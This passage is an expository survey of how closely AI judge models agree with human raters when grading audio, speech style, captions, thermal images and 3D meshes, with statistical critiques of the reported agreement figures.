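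Iskandar and colleagues' Llama-based model beat their smaller Qwen-based model on all six object-naming tests, yet all three judges gave its captions lower precision scores. The researchers suspect that the Qwen models had been trained earlier on more caption-like text, and so wrote captions that the judges scored higher. If so, the scores partly measure writing style, even though the judges were given pictures.

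Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Object*, used pictures as a second chance. Their questions ask models to compare two or three objects, and GPT-4o mini grades the open-ended answers in two steps:

1. It checks whether the answer agrees in meaning with the reference text.
2. If not, it checks whether pictures of the objects support the answer. The answer is wrong only if it fails both checks.

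The second step accepts correct answers that the reference doesn't cover, but it can also accept wrong answers that the first step rejected. If each check wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers, and the errors are independent, the two together accept 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of them.

Ide and colleagues were stricter when models had to describe how an object differs from an edited copy. They split the reference into separate changes, such as thicker legs or softer edges, and GPT-4o mini scored how many the model had identified. Any contradiction reduced the score to zero.

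To check GPT-4o mini's judging, Ide and colleagues had people audit 300 responses, and the auditors unanimously agreed with the judge on 273 (91.0%). The audit covered a simpler task than the two-step check. When a model had chosen the right option in a yes-no or multiple-choice question, GPT-4o mini decided whether its explanation was also right. The 91% is therefore weak evidence about how well the judge uses pictures, and it may overstate the judge's accuracy even on the simpler task. In a test of which parts fit together, GPT-4o mini accepted at most 2.5% of the explanations from existing models. If those verdicts were right, a judge that rejected every explanation in that test would have agreed with people almost every time. The 91% is less impressive if few of the 300 responses contained good explanations.

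The same test shows how hard it can be to judge geometry from a few pictures. Models had to decide which two of three parts fit together, if any, so guessing among the four possible answers would be right 25% of the time. LLaVA-7B and Molmo-7B, two open vision-language models, received one or two pictures of each part and chose correctly 20% to 23% of the time. A second picture raised their scores by only about two points. Existing models that received the point clouds did no better, so the use of pictures can't fully explain the low scores. LLaVA-7B and Molmo-7B are also small, and a stronger model might make better use of the same views. But a judge would need pictures of the joining surfaces to check such an answer, and one or two fixed views may not include them.

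Researchers also use judge models to clean training data, showing them rendered pictures of the objects. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B four views of each object with a question and an answer. The model kept good examples, corrected flawed answers, and rewrote or replaced examples whose questions were unrelated to the object. PointLLM-R's average caption score was 58.3 with this cleaning and 55.8 without it. The cleaning seems to have helped, although other judge models gave those scores.

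General-purpose judges also receive thermal images as pictures, with colours in place of temperatures. The most information is lost when the software fits the colours to each image's temperature range and omits the scale. A hand between 30 and 34 °C and a furnace wall between 300 and 700 °C can then have the same colours, so a judge grading written explanations of infrared images couldn't check a temperature given in degrees.

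### Transcripts and classifiers for speech

*Not the Same Protector* recovers some of what a transcript loses by adding measurements of pitch, loudness and pauses, and *Soloist* does so by having an audio model describe the recording. Both methods still omit anything that wasn't measured or described. For example, the average pitch of "I didn't take your keys" doesn't show whether the speaker stressed "I" or "your", and the stress changes what the sentence implies.

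*Style Amnesia*, a study of whether voice models keep to a requested speaking style, instead uses classifiers for single attributes of speech. These classifiers work from the sound itself rather than a stand-in for it. They are also easier to validate than a general judge, because researchers can test them on recordings with known labels.

But a classifier measures only what it was built to measure. An emotion classifier could detect that a voice sounds cheerful, as the user requested, but not whether the cheerfulness sounds forced or suits the bad news the voice is delivering. A set of classifiers can therefore check whether a model followed specific style instructions, but it can't replace a listener's overall judgement.

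### Withholding the signal on purpose

Some benchmarks deliberately withhold the signal from the judge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the judge only checks answers against a reference. The audio benchmark *MuLA-Bench* also gives a text-only judge reference answers, and 114 of 117 verdicts (97%) matched human review. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to over 99%.

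This design makes sense when the key is reliable. Suppose the key says "oboe" and the model under test answers "oboe". A judge that listens to the clip might mistake the oboe for a clarinet and reject the correct answer. It might also make the same mistake as the model under test and approve a wrong answer. A text-only judge can't make these listening errors because it only compares the answer with the key. Researchers can also choose a judge for its language skills, even if it doesn't accept audio, and use the same one for every modality.

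Without the signal, the judge depends entirely on the answer key. If the key is wrong, the judge will still grade by it, and high agreement with human reviewers won't reveal the problem if they also work from the key. Withholding the signal therefore works best for questions with short, definite answers, because a complete and correct key is easiest to write for them.

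## How closely audio judges agree with listeners

Generated speech usually has no reference answer to compare it with, so the judge has to assess the sound itself. Researchers test these judges by comparing their verdicts with those of listeners.

### Judging how a sentence is spoken

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, had four speech models say 20 sentences in a prescribed style, for example sarcastically, with a long "Oh" and stress on "exactly". The models also acted out 20 conversations, each playing both roles. Four people per task scored the results from 1 to 5, as did GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the average Pearson correlations between two graders over the 80 outputs of each task:

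| Graders | Style instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| A person and GPT-4o-audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that Gemini agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is a low standard, especially for role-play, because two people's scores correlated at only 0.596 on style instructions and 0.253 on role-play. Even with that much disagreement, a perfect judge could reach a correlation with one person of about √0.596 = 0.77 on style instructions and √0.253 = 0.50 on role-play. Gemini reached 0.64 and 0.32, and it had the advantage that the researchers combined five of its verdicts on each output, while each person scored an output once. With only 80 outputs, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.72, so the results can't show whether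 Gemini or a second person agrees more closely with a human rater.

Some of the agreement between judges and listeners may come from the words and not the delivery, because a judge could give the lowest scores from a transcript. On style instructions, a score of 1 meant that the speech had the wrong words. On role-play, the two lowest scores were for failing to play the roles and for poor dialogue.

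The judges were also more generous than people, which the correlations don't show. People gave the role-play of Step-Audio, an open model, 2.28 on average, while Gemini gave it 3.26 and GPT-4o-audio 3.87. People and judges also had to say whether each conversation was likely to be between real people. For conversations made by GPT-4o-mini-audio, people said yes 43% of the time. GPT-4o-audio said yes 96% of the time, almost as often as it did for recordings of real people (97%).

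### Which attributes a judge can compare

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, asked GPT-4o-Audio narrower questions about pairs of clips. Each of the six tests had about 200 pairs, and two people who had not labelled the data answered the same questions. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing gives 50%:

| Question | Plain prompt | Clips joined | Joined, with four examples | People |
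|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two pronunciations of a word match? | 46.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which synthetic English voice is better? | 70.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Which Mandarin clip is better? | 70.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Which synthetic Thai voice is better? | 65.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

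With the plain prompt, the model received the two clips as separate files with text between them. Joining puts both clips into one recording, separated by a gap, so the model can compare them without switching between text and sound. Joining alone added 20 points on pronunciation. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) uses the same format for Gemini, with one second of silence between the clips.

The examples were solved pairs that the model received before the real question. The average over the six tests was 60.2% both without examples and with four examples in separate files. Joining the test clips into one recording raised the average to 65.4%, and adding four examples, also joined into one recording, raised it to 66.9%. With eight examples it fell to 63.7%. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, and Manakul and colleagues picked the best prompt using the same pairs. The small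 differences between the better prompts may therefore be luck.

Giving the model a correct transcript raised its accuracy on pronunciation from 46% to 63%, but cut its accuracy on speed to 39% and on recognising speakers to 52%. With most prompts, the model was least accurate on speed. The researchers calculated the correct speed by dividing the number of speech sounds by the length of the clip, so a short program with a transcript would measure speed better than a judge model.

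GPT-4o-Audio matched people only when comparing pairs of synthetic English voices. The pairs came from the SOMOS dataset, and the researchers kept only those whose average human ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. A developer comparing two good synthesisers would face pairs with much closer ratings.

GPT-4o-audio was far worse at scoring clips one at a time than at comparing them. When the researchers had it rate each clip from 1 to 5 and counted the higher score as its choice, its accuracy on the three quality tests dropped from 65–71% to 46–53%. Its scores typically missed the human average by about 1.8 points. The weakness may lie in this model, since it also did poorly on style instructions, where Gemini did well even though the judges gave single scores there too. The style scale was also more concrete. It asked how many of the requested elements were present,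 while the quality scale asked for an overall impression.

The order of the clips had a large effect on the hardest questions. In 49.2% of the speed comparisons, GPT-4o-Audio picked the second clip as faster in both orders. Picking the second clip both times is right exactly half the time, which helps to explain why its accuracy on speed was so close to chance. When it compared the content of spoken chatbot answers, it picked the same answer in both orders 89.8% of the time. On SOMOS, order mattered less as the difference in human ratings grew.

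Every judge tested also favoured the longer of two spoken chatbot answers that people had rated as equally good. Running each pair in both orders removes the effect of order, but not the effect of length.

### Ranking systems and judging single clips

Manakul and colleagues also had a speech synthesiser read out about 7,800 pairs of written chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4o-Audio matched the human verdict (first, second or tie) on only 55.6% of pairs, where guessing would match 33%. Yet the chatbot ranking based on its verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 with the human ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 56.1% of verdicts, and its ranking also had a correlation of 0.973. Qwen2-Audio, an older open model, matched 32.9%, no better than guessing, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.615.

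Averaging explains how both figures can be true. Suppose listeners would give synthesiser A an average of 3.8 and synthesiser B an average of 3.5. A judge's score for any one recording is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often the judge's average puts A ahead, first with random errors only and then if the judge also overrates every recording from B by 0.4 points, perhaps because B speaks louder:

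| Recordings per synthesiser | Random errors only | B overrated by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47% |
| 100 | 98% | 24% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

The random error in the difference between two averages shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. Going from one recording each to 100 cuts its standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.14, small compared with the true gap of 0.3. A judge's consistent preference for something about B doesn't shrink, so more recordings make the wrong ranking more certain.

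Manakul and colleagues argue that the judge's bias towards long answers left their rankings intact because it mainly affected ties, about 20% of the data, and didn't favour particular systems. But the bias would favour a system trained on the judge's scores.

The correlation of 0.973 is also weak evidence about listening, because people compared the answers as text and the judge was instructed to ignore the voices. With only automatic transcripts, GPT-4o-Audio had an accuracy of 53.0% and a ranking correlation of 0.974.

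A second test, SpeakBench, did depend on the voice. It has 82 spoken requests, such as a request to tell a bedtime story in a whisper. Four annotators made 508 comparisons between the answers of 13 systems. The best method ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on each pair, with separate prompts for the words, the delivery and the technical quality, and took a majority vote. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for a single prompt.

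Much of that 0.91 comes from the wide differences between the systems, whose win rates with listeners ran from 12% to 80%. Among the five systems that listeners ranked third to seventh, with win rates between 56% and 67%, the correlation is −0.3. The listeners' order is also uncertain in that range, since each system had only about 78 comparisons, for a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The judge could separate the best systems from the worst, but it's unclear from these data whether it can separate similar ones. Similarly, in the speaking-style study, Gemini and GPT-4o-audio agreed with people on which model followed style instructions best, but not on the order of the other three.

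### Results with newer models

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemini models on recordings of a customer-service agent in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*. Three people scored 152 natural calls and 57 deliberately damaged clips from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. On five of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank correlation with the human raters was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with each other. Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the model could serve as a fourth rater.

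That conclusion is too generous. Neither correlation was above 0.17 on those five qualities, so the judge matched people who barely agreed with one another. The researchers say that most calls scored near the top of the scale, which left little difference between them to rank, and they prefer to count how often the judge came within one point of the human average. The judge did so on 92% of recordings for handling of accents. But the human average for that quality was 4.88, so a judge that gave every recording a 5 would have come within one point on at least 88%.

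The damaged clips are more informative because the right answer is known. The researchers cut off the peaks of the sound wave in eight clips, which makes speech harsh. The raters' average score for audio clarity fell by at least a point on all eight, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's clarity score didn't fall on any. It lowered its score for natural delivery on four of them instead, so it detected the damage but put it in the wrong category, where a developer who looked only at clarity scores would miss it.

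Newer models in the same family were not always better. Gemini 3.5 Flash was within one point of people's scores at least 60% of the time on all eight qualities, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level on only five, partly because it scored audio clarity 1.5 points lower than people did on average. It ranked recordings about as well as the other two models, but far more calls would fail if it were used with a pass mark set for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

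Linguists can also define the faults in advance. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, made synthetic speech with deliberate errors, such as stress on the wrong syllable or a euphoric voice announcing a dog's death. Three linguists checked 860 utterances for ten kinds of error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.46 for expressiveness to 0.82 for word stress. The judge models, which included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, were best at errors in individual words, but their results depended on the prompt and none was reliable across the whole range of errors. Because the errors were deliberate, Bamgbose and colleagues expect subtler natural ones to be harder to catch.

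Other tests of recent models found moderate agreement. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro with professional annotators on 200 clips. They agreed on 76.2% of verdicts about sound events (kappa 0.47). Their scores correlated at 0.55 for naturalness and 0.42 for expressiveness. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared models' ratings of 60 clips with average human ratings, and found correlations of 0.72 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.68 for GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024). With three other synthetic voices, Gemini 3.6 Flash's correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60, but the sample was too small to establish that the voice made a difference.

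*AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026) tested judges on edited videos with sound. An instruction might ask for thunder without any change to the picture, so the judge has to check both what changed and what stayed the same. Thirteen people ranked the outputs of several editing systems for 60 instructions, which gave 260 pairs. On average, two people agreed on 71.1% of pairs. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from 2025, agreed with a person on 67.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 66.2% and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 64.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so Qwen3-Omni covered about four fifths of the distance from chance to human agreement. These figures leave out pairs where a judge called a tie or changed its choice when the order changed. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower if the judge had to decide every pair.

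### Why the published figures differ

Prompts account for part of the spread in these results, as the 20-point gain from joining clips shows, but the task and the measure matter at least as much. Some of the highest figures come from tasks that can be judged from the words alone. For *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), eight listeners decided whether 40 one-minute clips were gibberish. Gemini, given only the transcripts, matched the majority on 36, with a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.76 between two listeners. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), text models graded voice assistants' answers against written checklists, and the best of them, o4 Mini, reached a kappa of 0.87 with people. Even when a judge receives the recording, agreement doesn't prove that it used the audio. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*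 (Park, 2026) found that when Qwen3-Omni-Thinking compared two clips joined into one recording, it often picked the same position even after the clips were swapped.

Measured agreement also depends on which human reference is used. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations between several synthetic voices, compared its judge with people on six qualities. Agreement was between 65% and 73% with individual annotators, and between 66% and 82% with the most common human label. The second method drops cases in which no label got two votes, which are probably the hardest. Both methods also give half a point when only the judge or only the human reference calls a tie, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%.

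*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable result, but it depends on both the task and the measure. The judges are three text models that receive no audio. They compare a written description of a voice with notes on the speaker's accent, pitch, pace and emotion. Thirteen listeners heard the recordings without the notes and chose the better description in 100 pairs. The judges' average scores matched the majority's choice in 85.9% of pairs, although two listeners agreed with each other on only 67.3%.

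The 67.3% implies that the average listener voted with the majority on at most about 81% of pairs, so the judges predicted the majority better than a typical listener did. This is possible because one listener's vote includes personal taste. For this reason, *SpeechCritic* (2026) treats human agreement as a reference point rather than a strict ceiling.

*AVENUE* also measured agreement with the majority of the other 12 people, which allows a fairer comparison. By that measure, Qwen3-Omni's agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5%, still below a single person's 79.2%. The majority vote therefore explains only about 5 of the 19 points between the two studies' headline figures. The tasks differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for most of the remaining gap is that Chandra and colleagues' judges had accurate notes on each voice, while Qwen3-Omni had to perceive what an edit had done.

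The judges agreed with listeners more often when the gap between the two descriptions' scores was larger. Chandra and colleagues sorted the pairs into five groups by the size of this gap, and agreement with the majority rose steadily from 73.3% in the group with the smallest gaps to 93.3% in the group with the largest. Each of these two groups had only 15 pairs, and the 11 correct verdicts in the group with the smallest gaps could be luck. A researcher could accept the verdicts with large gaps and send the close pairs to listeners, but would need several listeners per pair because people were often split on those too.

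## How closely judges of 3D objects agree with people, and how modalities compare

Agreement figures from different papers are hard to compare across modalities because the papers use different tasks, judges and human labels. Two benchmarks from 2025 avoid part of this problem by using one protocol for several modalities. Neither includes thermal images or molecules, and only one includes 3D objects.

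### Sound compared with text and images

Pu and colleagues covered 15 types of task, with 100 requests for each. Four models answered each request, and judges compared the answers in pairs. The judges either gave a verdict directly or first worked through a checklist written for that request. Ten of the paper's authors and two volunteers gave the human verdicts.

The five judges were less accurate individually than their majority vote. With checklists, individual judges matched people on an average of 61.2% of pairs when grading text, compared with 66.6% for the vote, and on 47.1% when grading generated images, video and audio, compared with 53.4% for the vote.

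These are the percentages of pairs on which the judge matched people in tasks that involve sound. The first number is for direct verdicts and the second is for verdicts with a checklist. A tie is a third possible verdict, so guessing gives 33%.

| Output graded | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a sound | 70 / 63 | 69 / 71 | 69 / 66 |
| Text about a video with sound | 53 / 71 | 49 / 73 | 52 / 68 |
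| Sound made from text | 26 / 46 | 38 / 37 | 51 / 43 |
| Sound made from an image | 68 / 10 | 69 / 66 | 58 / 60 |
| Sound made from a video | 38 / 39 | 33 / 33 | 41 / 38 |
| Edited sound | 58 / 12 | 68 / 64 | 39 / 39 |

The judges did reasonably well on text about sounds and were often close to guessing on sounds made from text or video. But modality can't be the whole explanation. On ordinary written answers, the same three judges matched people on only 44% to 53% of pairs when they gave direct verdicts, well below their results for text about sounds. The likely reason is that four strong models wrote those answers, so the pairs were close. The models that described sounds ranged from Gemini 1.5 Pro to much smaller open models, which makes the better answer easier to spot. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was therefore also grading some of its own answers.)

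GPT-4o's scores of 10% and 12% are far below chance because it called so many pairs ties. With a checklist, it called 94% of the pairs of edited sounds a tie, compared with 7% when it gave direct verdicts. With a checklist, it also called every pair of edited images and edited videos a tie. This gave it 69% on images, where 69% of people's verdicts were also ties, and 3% on videos, where people rarely chose a tie. Neither score measures how well it perceives images or videos. The checklists required separate verdicts on qualities such as clarity and coherence, and Pu and colleagues note that some of these mean little for a generated sound.

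### A benchmark that includes 3D objects

Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 3,725 human-labelled pairs of outputs across nine tasks. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the judge must pick the output that better meets it. For one pair of generated swords, the criterion is which looks sound enough to work as a real weapon.

Jin and colleagues tested 30 general-purpose models and five specialised judges, but only six of the general-purpose models accept audio. Their published averages for different tasks therefore cover different groups of judges. A fairer comparison uses the same six throughout: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three small open models. The first two columns give averages for these six, calculated from the published scores:

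| Output graded | Six judges, with ties | Six judges, ties dropped | GPT-4o, ties dropped | Gemini 2.0 Flash, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.5 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Text about an image | 56.0 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 67.9 |
| Text about a sound | 59.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Image | 53.8 | 63.6 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| 3D object | 51.1 | 63.6 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Sound | 34.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
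| (Guessing) | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Generated sound is the only task on which the six judges were, on average, about as accurate as guessing. The published percentages imply that people called only 15 of the 411 sound pairs a tie, so a judge that tossed a coin and never declared a tie would have scored 48%. With ties counted, the six judges averaged 34.8%, which looks worse than it should because they called many pairs ties when people had a preference.

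With ties dropped, each judge's score for sound has a margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-4o's score is consistent with guessing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's is better than chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 40.7%, which is further below 50% than chance would explain, so it tended to choose the clip that people had rejected. It's unclear why. All the clips came from one generator, Tango, which may have made them hard to tell apart, but the 3D objects also came from a single generator.

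Jin and colleagues list 3D objects among the tasks on which judges do notably worse. That is true of the average over all their judges, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more accurate on 3D objects than on images. The benchmark presents each object as pictures rendered from several sides, so neither model received the 3D object itself. HPSv2, a scorer trained to grade generated images, chose correctly on 70.5% of the 3D pairs. The test therefore measures how well a judge grades pictures of objects and can't show whether any model perceives a mesh or a point cloud.

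The criteria also make the benchmark partly a test of following instructions. When a criterion favoured an output that the judge would not otherwise have chosen, accuracy fell by 26 points for GPT-4o mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Three computer science PhD students, who also co-wrote the paper, wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 15% of the data because they disagreed about which output was better, so the remaining pairs are probably easier to judge than those a developer would meet. Only 302 labels are for 3D objects. Each pair had 4.2 criteria on average, so if every criterion counts as a separate label, the 3D result rests on about 70 pairs. The judges in both benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

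### Judging meshes without human labels

Many 3D generators produce a mesh, a surface made of small flat faces. In *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether vision-language models can compare meshes generated from a single photo. For each of 60 objects, they made one mesh with Stable Fast 3D and one with TripoSR, then damaged a copy of each by deleting faces. This gave four candidates and six possible pairs per object.

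The researchers scaled every mesh to the same size and rendered it from 24 fixed viewpoints. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, judged the candidates in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the roughly 26% of verdicts that changed with the order. The two judges agreed on 83% of the 120 pairs that both had labelled, with a kappa of 0.66.

Asaria and colleagues call the protocol reliable in the sense that the judges agree with each other, but they consulted no human raters. Two small vision-language models could easily share a weakness, such as a preference for smooth surfaces over accurate ones. Discarding inconsistent verdicts also removes many of the closest pairs, so the 83% applies only to comparisons clear enough to get consistent verdicts.

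The researchers then tested whether cheaper measures could replace the judges. Four of these check the geometry:

- whether the surface is closed
- whether each edge joins faces properly
- whether the surface avoids cutting through itself
- whether neighbouring faces are oriented consistently

A fifth measure uses CLIP, an older image encoder, to compute a similarity score from the rendered pictures. InternVL3's verdicts served as the ground truth, and the geometry score matched them in 62% of 262 pairs of meshes, while CLIP matched them in 48%. The target was 75%. Learning the best weights for the five measures didn't help, because nearly all the weight went to the check on edges.

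Asaria and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't train generators on such measures, since a generator could learn to produce tidy meshes that look no better. The warning is sensible, but the 62% probably understates how good the geometry score is. In 100 of the pairs, one mesh was a damaged copy of the other, and the intact one always got the better geometry score. InternVL3 picked the intact mesh in 80% of the TripoSR pairs but only 40% of the Stable Fast 3D pairs. Stable Fast 3D produces open shells, on which missing faces barely show.

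If the intact mesh counts as correct in all 100 pairs, the geometry score's accuracy rises to about 77%, above the target. Whether to count this way depends on the use, since missing faces that nobody can see may not matter in a film but can ruin a 3D print. On the 119 pairs that compared meshes from different generators, at least one of them damaged, the geometry score agreed with InternVL3 only 53% of the time. Those pairs have no human verdicts, so we can't tell which of the two was wrong when they disagreed.

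Another simple measure agreed with people much more closely in a different setting. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write code that builds 3D objects, and collected about 3,100 human votes on pairs of results. It also used SigLIP-2, a newer image encoder, to compare pictures of each object with pictures of a correct reference object from the same four angles. The models' average similarity scores correlated at 0.964 with their ratings from the human votes.

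The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues had a correct object to compare with and ranked models by averages over many objects. Ranking models this way is much easier than choosing between two meshes of the same chair.

### Using a mesh judge in training

In *Judging to Improve*, the same team used the same two judges to try to improve a furniture generator. Qwen2.5-VL chose the training examples and InternVL3 graded the results, so the generator couldn't succeed merely by learning the quirks of its own grader. The team ran into three problems that their first study hadn't revealed:

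1. When Qwen2.5-VL received seven images at once, it answered purely by position, and every verdict changed with the order. Showing it one combined image per candidate solved this.
2. The first pictures hid broken geometry.
3. Without a reference picture, a judge could prefer a clean mesh of the wrong object.

After changing the set-up, the team checked InternVL3 on pairs of meshes with an obvious difference in quality, and it preferred the better mesh 83% to 100% of the time. This is a useful minimum check, but it doesn't show that the judge can handle close pairs, and the team again had no human raters. According to InternVL3's verdicts, none of the six training methods improved on the original generator. The best one matched it, on only eight test objects.

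### What rendered pictures can hide

The second problem in *Judging to Improve* was how the objects were rendered. The generator can output an object as Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that blend into a smooth image. Pictures of the splats looked clean even when the corresponding mesh had holes, and the judge's choices split about evenly on pairs with an obvious defect. The team switched to four views of the mesh itself, coloured by the direction each part of the surface faces. This made the holes clearly visible, and the judge could then tell the objects in each pair apart.

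Better pictures can't reveal every fault. Asaria and colleagues say missing faces were barely visible in pictures 256 pixels across. Suppose a judge receives pictures at this resolution of a generated table that should be 1 m wide. If the table fills the frame, each pixel covers about 4 mm.

| Fault in the table | What the pictures show | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives its width as 1 cm | Nothing, because the software scales every object to the same size | Read the dimensions from the file |
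| A leg contains stray surfaces | Nothing, because the outside of the leg covers them | Cut the model open, or test for surfaces that cross |
| The top has a crack 2 mm wide | At most a faint line, half a pixel wide | Test whether the surface is closed |
| The underside is missing | Nothing, unless one view is from below | Add that view, or test whether the surface is closed |

A short program can easily find most of these faults, so geometry checks are worth running alongside a judge, even if they are poor at predicting what looks best. They can't replace the judge, because they can't determine whether the table resembles the one in the photo.

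Point clouds have a further problem, because a renderer usually draws each point as a small disc, which can hide the gaps between points. If the discs are 4 mm across, a flat surface looks solid whether its points are 1 mm or 2.5 mm apart, though the wider spacing leaves less than a sixth as many points. A judge that grades the pictures would rate the two clouds equally, although the sparser one may be useless for measuring fine detail.

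### People also judge from views

Pictures are largely good enough for judging visible quality, because people also view 3D data as pictures on a screen. For the same reason, agreement with people doesn't test whether a judge can detect hidden faults. If neither the person nor the judge can see the stray surfaces inside the table leg, they may agree perfectly that the table is fine.

People have the advantage of choosing how they view an object. In *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), human labellers could rotate and zoom each object, while the judges received a fixed set of pictures. The labellers marked nine kinds of defect, such as missing parts, fused parts and misplaced textures. Five trained annotators labelled each of 1,006 objects, and two professional 3D artists labelled a separate set of 129.

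Zhao and colleagues tried 84 combinations of camera positions, picture types and prompts on eight models. Fourteen views were no better than six, which suggests that fixed views aren't the judges' main handicap. Adding pictures of depth or surface direction also helped little. These results don't conflict with the furniture study, because the pictures Zhao and colleagues used already showed the mesh itself. All the camera layouts included views from above and below, so the results don't show that a judge could manage with a front view alone.

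Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's coefficient applied to yes-or-no labels. On labels where both artists agreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.298 for shape defects and 0.386 for texture defects. Without the pictures, it scored 0.096 and 0.034, so it was clearly using them. The best of the 12 judges in the main comparison did worse than trained human labellers.

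A newer model narrowed the gap on shape. Zhao and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra against the majority of the five annotators, and it scored 0.301, compared with 0.215 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same objects. On texture, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.169 and 0.168.

These low scores partly reflect disagreement among people. On the 129 objects the artists judged, they agreed with the annotators on 78.6% of shape labels (kappa 0.44) but only 57.6% of texture labels (kappa 0.16), so a judge could hardly match both groups on texture. The study also didn't have people label the objects from the fixed pictures the judges saw, so its results can't separate the effect of choosing one's own views from the effect of seeing better.

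On average, the judges caught 43% of the defects that most annotators had marked as severe, compared with 36% of all defects. Missing more than half of the severe defects makes them a poor safeguard, although Zhao and colleagues write that judges reliably find serious defects.

The objects came from two versions of one generator, so Zhao and colleagues could also test whether the judges identified the worse version on each defect. The versions differed significantly on six of the nine defects, according to the human labels. GPT-5.4 identified the worse version on five of those six, Gemini 3.1 Pro on four, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only one.

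## Experiments that change the voice and keep the words

A judge model can agree with listeners without using the sound of the voice. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on SpeakBench, a set of spoken requests collected by Manakul and colleagues. The model matched the human verdict on 51.4% of pairs when given the recordings and on 59.8% when given only transcripts. Expert raters graded the delivery separately, choosing among four verdicts. The model with the recordings matched them 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

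A more direct test keeps the words fixed, changes only how the speaker says them, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes as it should. A judge that uses only the words can't score above 50%.

Several experiments of this kind test only perception. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time from the audio, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), models did no better than chance at detecting pain in neutral sentences, but were almost always right when the speaker mentioned the pain. A judge has a harder task, because it must both recognize the emotion and decide which answer suits that emotion.

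### How an audit item works

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests both skills. Each item has two recordings of the same transcript that differ in emotion, and two spoken replies from a voice assistant, one written for each recording.

In the pairwise test, the judge receives one recording and both replies, and picks the reply that fits. This is close to how researchers normally use a judge. In the matching test, the judge receives both recordings and both replies, and matches each reply to a recording. This test is only a control, since a real evaluation has no second recording for comparison.

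The single-turn set has 189 sentences, each spoken twice with different emotions, such as anger and sadness, which gives 378 pairwise items. The multi-turn set has 500 pairs of conversations of about ten turns each, which gives 1,000 pairwise items. The two conversations in a pair have the same words, but the user's mood changes at different points, so the right reply depends on what upset the user.

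In one multi-turn item, the user asks for an inexpensive seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. The conversation moves on to a Chinese restaurant and a hotel, and the assistant gives a vague answer about how clean the hotel's bathrooms are. In recording A, the user sounds frazzled from the failed seafood search onwards, and the right reply apologises for not finding a seafood restaurant. In recording B, the user sounds happy until the final turn, and the right reply apologises for the vague answer about the bathrooms.

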